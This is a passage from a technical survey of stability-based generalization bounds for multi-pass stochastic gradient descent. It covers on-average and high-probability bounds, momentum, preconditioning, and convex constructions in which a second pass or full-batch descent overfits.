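This is the bound of Hardt and colleagues with m₁ in place of βc. For H = 3 the step sizes are of order 1/√t, and for H = 4 they need not shrink. The theorem doesn't cover every schedule of that order, since the step sizes must also be adjusted to the norm of the weights, which changes during training. Ma and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network with step sizes proportional to 1/(t‖w‖). Training accuracy was similar to that with 1/√t step sizes and better than with 1/t step sizes.

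Ordinary 1/t steps do badly here because the weights still shrink. For H = 3, ‖w‖ falls roughly like 1/log t, so the steps in the weights' direction fall like 1/(t log t), and their total grows only like log log T. Under extra conditions, including Polyak–Łojasiewicz, Ma and colleagues prove that the optimization error falls like a power of T with the new schedule, and like the same power of log T with some 1/t schedules.

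The assumption on the empirical risk excludes networks that memorize noisy labels. If the empirical risk falls below σ²/2, the generalization gap is at least σ²/2, so no bound that goes to zero could hold. The third assumption is also hard for ReLU networks to satisfy. The gradient of a smooth function can match a jump only to within half the jump's size, so γ must be at least half the jump. But the theorem allows more than one pass only if γ goes to zero as n grows. With smooth activations, such as the square of the ReLU, γ can be zero.

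The constants also limit the number of passes. The formula for m₁ gives a value of at least 4, and with γ = 0 the bound goes to zero only if the number of passes grows more slowly than n^(1/m₁), which is at most about 15 for n = 50,000. Ma and colleagues illustrate their conditions with the loss (v₁² + 2v₂²)^(3/2), for which m₁ is at least 34. On the unit sphere this loss lies between 1 and 2.83, so the gap cannot exceed 1.83. With the smallest constants the theorem allows and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.88 after one pass, 1.7 after two and 2.6 after three, so it is vacuous from the third pass on. The true gap is zero, because this loss is the same for every example.

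## Average-case, data-dependent and high-probability versions of the stability bounds

Uniform stability takes the worst case over training sets, so in the two-valley example one extremely unlikely training set was enough to keep ε large. The constant L is also a worst case, because it is the length of the longest gradient anywhere SGD might go, even if SGD never goes there. For the squared loss with unconstrained parameters, no finite L exists, so the theorems of Hardt and colleagues do not apply.

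Those theorems also bound only the expected gap, which can be zero even when the gap is large on every training set, for example 0.5 on half of them and −0.5 on the other half. Someone with a single training set would rather have a bound that holds for almost every set.

### Training loss in place of the longest gradient

By the identity in the opening section, the expected gap equals the average effect of one swap on the loss at the swapped example, when the data are random. An average over data sets is therefore enough. Lei and Ying use the swapped training sets S⁽ⁱ⁾ from that identity, in which a new draw replaces the i-th example of S. A procedure A has on-average model stability s if

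(1/n) Σᵢ E‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² ≤ s²

where the expectation covers the data, the new draws and the procedure's own randomness.

Their main tool is an inequality for nonnegative, β-smooth losses:

‖∇f(w; z)‖² ≤ 2β f(w; z)

A gradient step of size 1/β lowers a nonnegative β-smooth loss by at least ‖∇f(w; z)‖²/(2β). Since the loss can't fall below zero, ‖∇f(w; z)‖² ≤ 2βf(w; z). An example that the model already fits well therefore has a small gradient and moves the parameters very little. For the squared loss (w − z)², both sides of the inequality equal 4(w − z)².

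Now run the growth recursion again for convex losses of this kind, with replacement and η ≤ 2/β. Steps on shared examples still add no distance. A step on the differing example adds at most ηₜ times the sum of the two runs' gradient lengths. On average over which example differs, √(2βF_S(wₜ)) bounds each length in expectation, so

average distance after T steps ≤ (2√(2β)/n) Σ ηₜ E√F_S(wₜ)

This is the old bound, (2L/n)Σηₜ, with L replaced by a quantity that shrinks as training succeeds. Smoothness also turns distance into loss without a Lipschitz constant:

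**expected gap ≤ s √(2β E[F_S(A(S))]) + βs²/2**

For K passes with a constant step size, Lei and Ying's recursion for the squared distance gives s² ≤ 8eβη²K(K + 1)F̄, where F̄ is the average empirical risk during the run. With β = 1, η = 0.01 and ten passes, the bound on the generalization gap is 0.41 if the empirical risk stays at 0.5, which allows gradients of length 1. That is about twice the uniform bound of 0.2, because the constants are worse. If the empirical risk is 0.01 throughout, the bound falls to 0.008.

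These formulas use the loss itself rather than its excess over the minimum, because when no single model fits every example, individual gradients stay large even at the best fit. Lei and colleagues, whose 2026 paper on momentum builds on this method, point out that smoothness alone cannot justify using the excess, since that would give a rate of 1/n and contradict the 1/√n lower bound.

### Faster rates when the best model has little error

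Adding the optimization error gives an excess risk that depends on F(w⋆), the risk of the best model. In the form that Lei and colleagues prove, which covers plain SGD as the case without momentum, the excess risk after K passes is of order

- √(F(w⋆)/n) if F(w⋆) is at least 1/n, with η of order 1/(K√(nF(w⋆)))
- 1/n if F(w⋆) is smaller, with η of order 1/K

The number of passes has no upper limit as long as η shrinks to match. The losses must be nonnegative, convex and smooth, but need not be Lipschitz. With n = 10,000, and leaving out constants, the rates come to:

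| Risk of the best model | Excess risk | η for one pass | η for ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 or less | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the top row ηT is 100, the value that balanced the two terms of the lower bound for general smooth convex problems. In the bottom row it is 10,000, so low noise allows ηT to be a hundred times larger. This partly supports the conjecture that long training does no harm when one model fits every example, but the proof still limits ηT to order n.

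Lei and Ying had already obtained a rate of 1/n in 2020 for the case where the best model makes no errors (F(w⋆) = 0), using a constant step size η of at most 1/(2β) and a number of iterations T of order n. They calculated that the uniform bound of Hardt and colleagues gives a rate no better than 1/√n, even in this case.

### The starting point

A run that begins near a good model has less to learn from any one example. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, put this into a bound for a single shuffled pass of T ≤ n steps. For smooth convex losses and step sizes c/√t, the average effect of a swap is of order

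√(c(F(w₁) − F(w⋆))) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n

where w₁ is the starting model and σ² bounds the variance of the gradients. The uniform bound for the same step sizes is of order √T/n, or 0.01 for one pass over 10,000 examples. Here a starting excess risk of 0.01 and σ = 0.01 bring both terms down to about 0.0001 (again without constants). If σ is near 1, the second term is as large as the uniform bound and a good start gains nothing.

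Their non-convex theorem has the same form as Hardt and colleagues' bound for step sizes c/t, but replaces β with a quantity that depends on the average curvature and risk at the starting point w₁ and on the gradient noise. They suggest comparing several starting points, such as models pre-trained on other tasks, and choosing one with low risk and low curvature.

This can make little difference under the theorem's step-size condition, which requires c to be at most 1/(16β² log²T). With L = β = 1 and one pass over 50,000 examples, c is at most about 0.0005 and the step sizes sum to about 0.006. SGD therefore moves the parameters by at most about 0.006, so the curvature at the start describes the whole run. For such short steps, the older formula already gives a bound of about 0.00004.

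### Momentum

Many people train with momentum, which moves the model along a running sum of past gradients:

vₜ = θvₜ₋₁ + gₜ,  wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηvₜ

With momentum θ = 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the model by 10η times its length, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum speeds up training but may hurt generalization.

Lei and colleagues bound the damage for every θ below 1, under the same assumptions as before and sampling with replacement. The condition on η is stricter. At θ = 0.9, it must be at most about 0.0025/β. The on-average distance between two runs then satisfies

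s² ≤ (2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + K/(1 − θ)²) · 8eβη²K F̄

so for the same η, momentum worsens s by a factor of order at most (1 − θ)^(−3/2), or about 32 for θ = 0.9.

Comparing runs with the same η puts momentum at a disadvantage, because at θ = 0.9 its steps are effectively ten times as long. If η is multiplied by 1 − θ to compensate, the large bracket becomes 2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ) + K, compared with 2 + K for plain SGD. At equal training loss and θ = 0.9, the momentum bound on s is then 2.6 times as large as the plain SGD bound after 10 passes and 1.3 times as large after 100. The ratio falls because the first term in the momentum bracket doesn't grow with K.

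The resulting excess risk has the same order as for plain SGD, √(F(w⋆)/n) or 1/n, once the number of passes is at least of order 1/(1 − θ). The step size is 1 − θ times the one for plain SGD, and the number of passes again has no upper limit. Nesterov momentum has the same rates. These bounds give no reason to prefer momentum, because they only get worse as θ rises.

Averaging makes a large difference here. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth convex problem on which the uniform stability of full-batch gradient descent with Nesterov's growing momentum worsens exponentially with the number of steps. Lei and colleagues later proved that the on-average model stability of the stochastic method with any such momentum schedule worsens at most polynomially.

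### Preconditioning

Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient before using it. In the simplest version, a fixed matrix P multiplies every gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜP∇f(wₜ; z)

Vary, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*, study how the preconditioner matrix P affects the excess risk when SGD samples with replacement for any number of passes. The central quantity in their answer is the effective dimension, tr(H⁻¹Σ), where the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss and the matrix Σ bounds the covariance of the gradients. When H and Σ have the same eigenvectors, the effective dimension is the sum, over those directions, of the noise variance divided by the curvature.

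Suppose that the curvature of every example's loss lies between αH and βH, and that n is at least 4(β/α) times the condition number of PH (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest). With step sizes that fall like 1/t, the excess risk after enough steps is at most

(64/r) · [E tr(PHPΣ_S)/(t + 1) + tr(PΣ) · (1/√(n(t + 1)) + 1/n)]

where Σ_S is the counterpart of Σ on the training set and r = 2αβ/(α + β) times the smallest eigenvalue of PH. More passes shrink every term except the last, tr(PΣ)/n. With P = H⁻¹, that term becomes tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n. No estimator can do better than 0.14 tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(αn) in the worst case, so the order is optimal, although the constants differ by a factor of more than 200.

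The proof must handle gradients on reused examples, which depend on a model that those same examples helped to produce. Vary and colleagues bound this dependence by a multiple of the squared distance between the two runs. Strong convexity shrinks that distance at every step, and once n passes the threshold, the shrinkage outweighs the dependence.

A bad choice of P can greatly increase the excess risk. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, with nearly all of the gradient noise in the steep direction. Plain SGD needs long steps to make progress in the shallow direction, and those steps amplify the noise in the steep one. By the single-pass lower bound, the excess risk of plain SGD with the usual 1/t steps is at least 100 times the optimal rate.

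The strongly convex bound depends on P however long training runs, but this dependence should disappear because every preconditioner eventually leads to the same minimizer of the empirical risk. A second theorem, for the end of training, replaces strong convexity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For any P, it bounds the excess risk by a multiple of the optimization error plus a term of order tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n. It also assumes that the minimizers for two neighbouring training sets match up in a particular way.

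### From the average training set to almost every one

All the bounds so far concern expectations. Bousquet and Elisseeff also wanted a bound for a single training set, so they used the bounded differences inequality. By this inequality, if changing any one of n independent inputs changes a quantity by at most b, then with probability at least 1 − p the quantity exceeds its mean by at most b√(n log(1/p)/2).

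Apply this to the generalization gap of an ε-uniformly stable procedure whose losses lie between 0 and M. Swapping one example changes the population risk by at most ε and the empirical risk by at most ε + M/n, so b = 2ε + M/n. The deviation is therefore of order

ε√(n log(1/p)) + M√(log(1/p)/n)

The right-hand term is sampling error, which would be present even for a fixed model. To keep the left-hand term equally small, ε must be of order 1/n, but the tuned step sizes for smooth convex losses give an ε of order 1/√n. With n = 10,000, M = 1, ε = 0.01 and p = 0.01, the deviation bound is about 3, which is vacuous. It stays near 3 for larger n as long as ε = 1/√n.

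The factor √n arises because the inequality allows for n swaps that all move the gap in the same direction, but the gap varies much less than that. Let x₁, …, xₙ be random signs and let the i-th contribution be εxᵢ times the sum of all the other signs. Changing another sign changes this contribution by only 2ε, yet changing one sign can shift the total by almost 4εn. The average of the contributions is ε(T²/n − 1), where T is the sum of all the signs. Since |T| is typically about √n, the average is typically of order ε, and it exceeds 5.6ε only about once in a hundred draws. The total stays small because each contribution averages to zero over its own random sign.

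Feldman and Vondrák made the first improvement in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018). Their *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) reduced the order to ε + 1/√n, up to logarithms, which gave the first nearly optimal high-probability bounds for multi-pass SGD. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shortened the proof and removed one logarithm. Thanh Nguyen-Cung and Binh Nguyen removed the last factor of log n in 2026, first in an August preprint on losses and then more generally in November, in *Algorithmic Stability I*.

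The table gives the stability term of each bound for p = 0.01 and ε = 1/√n, with every unstated constant set to 1.

| Bound | Stability term | n = 10,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | ε√(n log(1/p)) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(ε log(1/p)) | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε log n log(n/p) | 1.3 | 0.042 |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019 | ε log n log(1/p) | 0.42 | 0.0085 |
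| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε log(1/p) | 0.046 | 0.0005 |

Both the logarithms and the constants matter at realistic sample sizes. With the explicit constants of the August proof, which include a factor of 33, the last bound is vacuous at n = 10,000. For ε = 1/√n, it becomes informative only above roughly 180,000 examples.

### Matching lower bounds

Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that ε + M/√n is the right order for the bound on the generalization gap. Their examples point in one of 4n² directions, each with a random sign, so a training set often has no repeated directions. The learner shifts its prediction slightly towards the sign it saw in each direction. This always lowers the loss on the training set, but on new data it helps and hurts equally often. Half of the directions also have a loss twice as large as the others, and a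 training set can by chance contain too few of them. With probability at least 3/64, the gap is at least ε/4 + M/(32√n).

That probability is fixed, so the result leaves open whether rare training sets must be worse by a factor of log(1/p). Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed a single learner that has this behaviour for every p down to about e^(−cn), where c is a constant. The random-sign example doesn't work here because its contributions grow with n, while a real loss stays below M. Dewasurendra's learner instead checks exponentially many random features and responds only when one of them lines up with the training data.

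This example is artificial and isn't SGD, but it shows that any proof that uses only ε and M must keep the term ε log(1/p). A sharper bound for SGD has to use another property of SGD or the loss.

### Randomized algorithms, gradients and fast rates

The high-probability theorems above are for deterministic procedures. They apply to shuffled SGD with a constant step size once the shuffle is fixed, because for smooth convex losses the stability bound 2L²ηK holds for every order. They apply less directly to with-replacement SGD, because a run can happen to draw the differing example many times.

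The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen requires stability only in root mean square over the algorithm's random choices. For smooth convex losses, this worsens SGD's stability bound very little. Over K passes, the root mean square of the number of times SGD encounters the differing example is at most √(K² + K), so after ten passes at η = 0.01 and L = 1 the stability bound is 0.21 instead of 0.20. The theorem then bounds the root mean square of the gap over the random choices, for all but a fraction p of training sets. An individual run can still have a larger gap, but at most 1% of runs have a gap above ten times the root mean square.

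The same theorem covers gradients, which matters for neural networks. Training may stop where the gradient of the empirical risk is small, without any guarantee that the gradient of the population risk is small too. If one swap changes the gradient on any example by at most ε_g, the two gradients differ by at most order

ε_g log(1/p) + √(V log(1/p)/n) + L log(1/p)/n

where V is the variance of the gradient on a new example at the trained model. The number of parameters does not appear. The bound for losses likewise uses the variance of the loss instead of its maximum, so if ε and the population risk are both of order 1/n, the gap is as well.

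Without such low variance, stability below M/√n does not reduce the generalization gap, because sampling error dominates. The excess risk can still be much smaller, because the same sampling error affects both the trained model and the best model and largely cancels. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, used this cancellation to prove a high-probability excess risk bound of order L² log n log(1/p)/(γn) for the exact minimizer of γ-strongly convex losses. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the log n here too. At p = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this lowers the factor multiplying L²/(γn) from 42 to 4.6, ignoring constants. Applying Markov's inequality to the expectation bound gives a factor of 100.

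High-probability guarantees for several passes can also be proved without stability. In *Generalization Performance of Multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent with Convex Loss Functions*, Lei, Hu and Tang (2021) first bound the norm of the parameter vector during training, then bound the gap for all models within that bound at once. They don't assume smooth losses or bounded gradients, so the result covers both the hinge loss and the squared loss. With step sizes proportional to t^(−a), for a between 1/2 and 1, the excess risk is of order log^(3/2)(n/p)/√n after about n^(1/(2(1−a))) steps, provided that the best predictor has parameters of finite norm. For n = 10,000, that means about 10 passes at a = 0.6 and 10,000 passes at a = 0.75. The logarithmic factor alone is 51 at n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, so the theorem is useful only for its rate.

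At a = 0.6, this is far fewer than the n² steps required in the stability proofs for losses with kinks. The difference arises because Lei, Hu and Tang require the loss to depend on w only through one inner product, ⟨w, x⟩, where x is the input, as in linear and kernel methods. Bassily and colleagues drove two runs apart with a maximum over thousands of separate parameters, which is not a loss of this form.

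## Constructed problems in which a second pass ruins the model

For losses with kinks, the stability bounds are vacuous after a single pass with the usual step size of order 1/√n, even though the classical proof guarantees a good model in this setting. Koren and colleagues constructed convex problems on which the generalization gap of single-pass SGD is large, so the bounds are not vacuous merely because the proofs are weak. On these problems SGD does well on new data and badly on its own training set, which they call benign underfitting.

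### Good on new data, bad on the training set

Each example z in the construction is a list of d zeros and ones, and each entry is 1 with a tiny probability δ. The main part of the loss is the Euclidean norm of w over the coordinates where z has a 1. The model w = 0 has zero loss on every example. Since ones are rare, every model in the unit ball has an expected loss of at most √δ on new data from this part.

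The number of parameters d is so large that, at every step, some entries were, by chance, 1 in all the earlier examples. A second part of the loss, which has many kinks, makes SGD move the parameter for one such entry by η each time. Later examples almost certainly have a 0 in that entry, so no later gradient undoes the move.

With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, w has 10,000 entries of size 0.01 after one pass, so its length is 1. The first example has a 1 in nearly all of these entries and a loss of about 1, while the last example has a 1 in almost none. The average training loss is about 0.67. The training loss at w = 0 and the trained model's loss on a new example are both about 0.

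In general, the optimization error and the generalization gap are both at least of order min(η√n, 1/(η√n)), which is a constant at η = 1/√n. A gap this large means that single-pass SGD is unstable here even on average over data sets, so no form of stability can explain why it works.

In this example the gap is harmless because the empirical risk is above the population risk. For convex losses, the population risk can exceed the empirical risk by at most order 1/√n in expectation after a tuned single pass. This follows from a result of Koren and colleagues, who prove that the lowest empirical risk is at most 4LR/√n below that of w⋆ in expectation, where R is the diameter of the region. If the average of the losses is convex but not every individual loss is, the empirical risk can be below the population risk by order η²n while the population risk is still good.

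Adding a penalty doesn't remove the gap, which is still of order 1/(γ√n) in the worst case for γ-strongly convex losses and step sizes 1/(γt). Reducing it to order 1/√n would require γ of order 1, and a penalty that strong would significantly increase the population risk.

For n = 10,000, the number of parameters in the first construction has more than 100,000 digits. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, reduced the number to order n², and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced it to order n log n.

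Underfitting can also persist in later passes. Koren and colleagues show that after K shuffled passes, the worst-case optimization error is at least of order n^(−1/4)K^(−3/4), whatever the step size. With-replacement SGD guarantees an error of order 1/√(nK). For n = 10,000 and K = 10, ignoring constants, the error is 0.018 with shuffling and 0.003 with replacement. Shuffling can therefore make SGD fit the training set more slowly when the loss has kinks. For smooth losses, the error with reshuffling is never of worse order than with replacement.

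### The theorem about the second pass

Vansover-Hager and colleagues found problems where SGD fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data, though only after the first pass.

Their theorem covers any n of at least 24, any number of passes K from 2 to n², and any constant step size η. For each choice there is a convex, 4-Lipschitz loss on the unit ball, with 512n + 1 parameters, on which SGD has an excess risk of at least order

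**min(η√T + 1/(ηT), 1)**

with probability at least 1/2 over the training set. This holds for single-shuffle SGD, multi-shuffle SGD and every other sequence of orders. It also holds whether SGD returns the final model, the average of all models, or the average over any last stretch of the run.

The step size η = 1/√n gives the best rate for one pass, but after two passes η√T is √2, so the excess risk can stay constant as n grows. Smaller steps only partly fix this. The sum η√T + 1/(ηT) is smallest at η = T^(−3/4), where it equals 2T^(−1/4). For two passes over 10,000 examples, that is about 0.17, while the corresponding expression for a single pass, η + 1/(ηn), can be as low as 0.02. Multi-pass SGD needs n² = 100 million steps to reach 0.02, the same number needed in the stability proof.

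The theorem assumes a constant step size η for the whole run. It therefore doesn't cover a schedule that cuts η to nearly zero after the first pass, which would keep the good first-pass model.

### How the construction works

The main idea is a direction that costs nothing on any training example but is costly on half of all new ones.

1. **A set of directions.** Let d = 256n. Among the lists of d zeros and ones there is a set U of at least 2ⁿ vectors, each with 7d/16 ones, such that any two of them share at most 5d/16 ones. Random lists come close to this already, since two of them share d/4 ones on average.

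2. **The examples.** Each example V is a random subset of U that contains each vector with probability 1/2.

3. **The loss.** The main part of the loss has a flat floor. It rises above the floor only if w lines up closely enough with some vector in V. If w points along a vector u₀ from U, its inner product with u₀ is proportional to 7/16, and its inner product with any other vector in U is proportional to at most 5/16. The floor ends at 5/16, so the loss rises only on examples that contain u₀.

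4. **The bad direction.** A given vector is missing from all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since U has at least 2ⁿ vectors, there is a chance of at least 63% that some vector u₀ is missing from all of them. Moving towards u₀ then leaves the training loss unchanged, but half of all new examples contain u₀.

5. **The push.** SGD on this loss alone would stay at its starting point, w = 0, which is a best model. So the construction adds a small term such as max(0, −w₁, …, −w_d), which is zero as long as no parameter is negative. At w = 0 all its pieces tie. Zero is therefore a valid subgradient, and so is the slope along any single parameter. With the first choice SGD stays put, and with the second it raises that parameter by η.

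During the first pass, the subgradient is always zero and the model does not change. From the second pass on, the subgradient steps raise exactly the parameters where u₀ has a 1. Every model has the lowest possible empirical risk throughout, so monitoring the training loss would not detect the damage.

The loss in steps 1 to 4 comes from Vitaly Feldman's *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2016). Feldman proved that some empirical minimizers can generalize poorly when the number of parameters is proportional to n. He left open whether gradient methods ever reach these minimizers, because a gradient method that starts at zero on his loss stays there.

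We can calculate the excess risk from step 3. Suppose SGD raises each parameter where u₀ has a 1 by the same amount s, and the loss divides inner products by √d to keep its gradients bounded. On an example that contains u₀, the loss is (7/16 − 5/16)s√d, or s√d/8, above the floor. Half of the new examples contain u₀, so the excess risk is s√d/16.

One pass has too few steps to raise 112n parameters one at a time, so each step moves every parameter in a block of 768 by η/√768. SGD reaches its final model a third of the way through the second pass. That model has an excess risk of about 0.036 η√n if the steps are small enough to keep it inside the unit ball.

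The average of all models includes n copies of the starting point, which would pull the average back onto the floor. Vansover-Hager and colleagues therefore shift the loss so that the starting point sits at the edge of the floor, and they lower the parameters where u₀ has a 0 as well as raising the others. The average model then has a quarter of the final model's excess risk.

For many passes, raising each parameter once is not enough. A modified push also allows steps that take two equal neighbouring parameters and raise one by η while lowering the other by η. Each of these steps adds 2η² to the squared distance from the start, and raising a parameter from zero adds η². The parameter values eventually form a staircase, and the walk can continue for on the order of d³ steps while the distance keeps growing like η√T.

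### Removing the choice of subgradient

So far the construction has relied on picking a convenient subgradient at every tie, using knowledge of all the examples. The theorem, however, holds for every rule for choosing subgradients. Vansover-Hager and colleagues remove this reliance with a method from Livni (2024), *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*.

The method adds one parameter x that stores the history. Each possible example z gets a number a(z), and a tiny extra term in the loss changes x at every step to

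x ← (1 − γη)x + γη a(z)

where γ is very small. For suitable numbers a(z), any two different histories lead to different values of x. The current model alone then determines which examples SGD has used and which subgradient should come next.

The last step is to replace the loss with one that has no kink at any model SGD can visit. For fixed η and T and a finite set of possible examples, SGD can visit only finitely many models. The new loss is the maximum of the tangent planes that the construction uses at these models, so it is convex. The extra term in x ensures that, at each of these models, its own plane lies strictly above all the others. The gradient there is therefore unique, and SGD follows the planned path whichever subgradient rule it uses.

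The result is limited because the loss is designed for one particular step size, number of steps and way of averaging. The theorem also assumes the starting point is zero, so it does not cover a random start.

### Why the first pass is safe and random draws take longer

During the first pass, every example is new, so each has probability 1/2 of containing any given vector that SGD might move towards. If SGD started moving towards some u in the middle of the pass, about half of the remaining examples would contain u, and their gradients would push the model back. With r examples left, the chance that none of them contains u is 2⁻ʳ. SGD is therefore certain to avoid this push only when no new examples remain, which is consistent with the classical single-pass guarantee.

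This also explains why the two constructions use different directions. Benign underfitting uses a direction that is common among the examples already processed and rare in the population. The second-pass construction uses one that is missing from the training set but common in the population, and such a direction can be chosen only once the whole training set is known.

With-replacement SGD takes longer to use the whole training set. For n = 10,000, the standard coupon-collector calculation gives a 50% chance that it needs more than about 96,000 draws. Until then, the unused examples act as new ones and can push the model back. Vansover-Hager and colleagues therefore prove their lower bound for with-replacement SGD from 2n log n steps onward (about 184,000 here), and the bound holds with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2.

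For the first n random draws, however, Koren and colleagues prove that with η = R/(L√n), a weighted average of the models has an expected excess risk of at most 10LR/√n. For L = R = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.1.

The proof relies on two facts. First, the draw at step t is a new example with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n, so most early steps use new examples. Second, even the best fit to t examples beats w⋆ on them by only order 1/√t, so repeated draws can make the excess risk look only slightly smaller than it is. The weights favour early models, which were trained on the largest share of new examples. Occasional repeats are therefore harmless, even for losses with kinks. Neither theorem covers the range between 10,000 and 184,000 steps.

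### The matching upper bound

The lower bound for shuffled SGD has a matching upper bound. Vansover-Hager and colleagues add the stability bound for losses with kinks to the optimization error of shuffled SGD and find, for L = 1 and a region of diameter 1, an excess risk of at most

1/(2ηT) + 10η√T + 12ηK + η/2

The lower bound lacks the term 12ηK. When K ≤ n, K is at most √T, so the two bounds still have the same order. Beyond n passes, ηK becomes the largest term, and nobody knows whether it is needed.

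Stability therefore gives the right order from the second pass on but not during the first, while the classical proof gives it only during the first. The agreement is only in order, so the upper bound can still be vacuous, as it is for two passes over 10,000 examples at η = 0.01, where it is about 14.

### How large the proved damage is

The proved constants are small. If we rescale the loss so that L = 1 and set η = 1/√n to compare with the running example, the proof gives an excess risk of at least 0.00028 for the average of all models after two passes. This lower bound exceeds the single-pass guarantee of 1/√n only above about 13 million examples, when the model has more than 6 billion parameters. For the final model, the lower bound is four times as large and exceeds the guarantee above about 800,000 examples.

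For 34 or more passes, the constant in the proof is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the step that removes the choice of subgradient halves it. After the same rescaling, the proved damage is about 0.000005, which exceeds the single-pass guarantee only with more than roughly 37 billion examples. This case has a different and looser proof than the two-pass case, so the smaller figure does not mean that 34 passes are safer than two.

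Comparing the excess risk with 1/√n is a stricter test than needed to tell whether the second pass does any harm. On these problems SGD starts at a best model and stays there throughout the first pass, so nearly all of its excess risk comes from later passes.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and a computer could not carry out this version of the construction for realistic n because the parameter x would need too many bits. Each example is a subset of a set of at least 2ⁿ vectors, so writing one down takes at least 2ⁿ bits. At n = 24, the smallest size the theorem covers, that is about 17 million bits per example, and x must distinguish every possible sequence of such examples, which a 64-bit number cannot do.

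The damage also requires a model with many parameters relative to the data. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* that order d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to logarithms, are enough for every model within ε of the lowest empirical risk to have an excess risk of order ε. With-replacement SGD with η = 1/√n has an optimization error of order 1/√n after any number of passes. With at most √n parameters (100 for 10,000 examples), its excess risk therefore stays of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, however many passes it makes. Many neural networks have many parameters relative to their data, but their losses are not convex and, unlike the constructed problems, they are not designed around a particular step size.

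### Full-batch gradient descent and empirical minimizers

The second-pass theorem grew out of work on full-batch gradient descent, which has no first pass covered by the single-pass guarantees because its first step uses every training example.

*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) was the first paper to show that gradient descent can overfit where single-pass SGD does not. Each example is a random list of zeros and ones, and the loss penalizes a parameter only where the list has a 1. With n training examples and more than 2ⁿ parameters, some entry is likely to be 0 in every training example. Raising that parameter doesn't increase the training loss, but it increases the loss on half of all new examples. As in the later constructions, a term with kinks then drives gradient descent towards such parameters.

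"SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)" concludes that gradient descent needs order 1/ε⁴ steps to guarantee an excess risk of ε, while single-pass SGD needs order 1/ε². Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² does not change this. With the standard step sizes for such a penalty, the worst-case excess risk is at least of order 1/(λ√T) + λ, which is at least of order T^(−1/4) for every λ.

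Later papers reached the same order with far fewer parameters. Every bound in the table holds up to a constant factor and stops growing once it reaches a constant.

| Source | Method | Number of parameters | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues, 2021 | Full-batch gradient descent | more than T · 2ⁿ | η√T + 1/(ηT) |
| Schliserman and colleagues, 2024 | Full-batch gradient descent | order n² for T = n | η√T + 1/(ηT) |
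| Livni, 2024 | Full-batch gradient descent | order n + T^(1/3) | η√T + 1/(ηT) |
| Vansover-Hager and colleagues, 2025 | Shuffled SGD, two or more passes | 512n + 1 | η√T + 1/(ηT) |
| Burla and Livni, 2026 | Full-batch gradient descent, ηT above √n | 6n | √(ηT/n^1.5) |

Livni also shows that the worst-case excess risk of gradient descent falls as the number of parameters d decreases. With η = 1/√T and at most n^1.5 steps, it is at least of order d/n + 1/√n. Ignoring constants, for 10,000 examples this bound is 0.02 with 100 parameters, 0.11 with 1,000 and of constant order with 10,000. Carmon and colleagues show that no empirical minimizer does worse than this up to logarithms, so in the worst case gradient descent is no better than the worst empirical minimizer, up to the same factors.

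All of these constructions have both good and bad empirical minimizers, and the method ends up at a bad one. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a problem with 6n parameters that, with probability at least 1/2, has only one empirical minimizer, which is bad. This answered a question that Feldman left open in 2016.

In their problem, each example is a number from 1 to 2n. One part of the model, the message, has 2n entries. The loss on example i contains a linear term that pushes entry i one way and the other entries slightly the other way, so at the minimum of the empirical risk the message shows which numbers occurred in the training set. A second part of the model, with 4n entries, holds a direction of the kind Feldman used. A convex term links the two parts. It contains a linear function for each possible set of occurring numbers,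 each function decreases in one direction, and the message determines which function is active. The active function's direction adds no loss on the training set but adds loss on at least half of new examples. A small strongly convex term makes the minimizer unique.

Any method therefore fails if its optimization error is below order n^(−3/2), as Burla and Livni show. With-replacement SGD with step sizes of order n^(−3/2) reaches that accuracy after order n³ steps, while the stability proof guarantees a good model after n² steps of that order. In the worst case, then, training n times longer with almost the same small steps turns a good model into a bad one. For 10,000 examples, this is an increase from about 10,000 passes to about 100 million. The proved damage is again small, below 0.006 for a loss with L = 1 on the unit ball.

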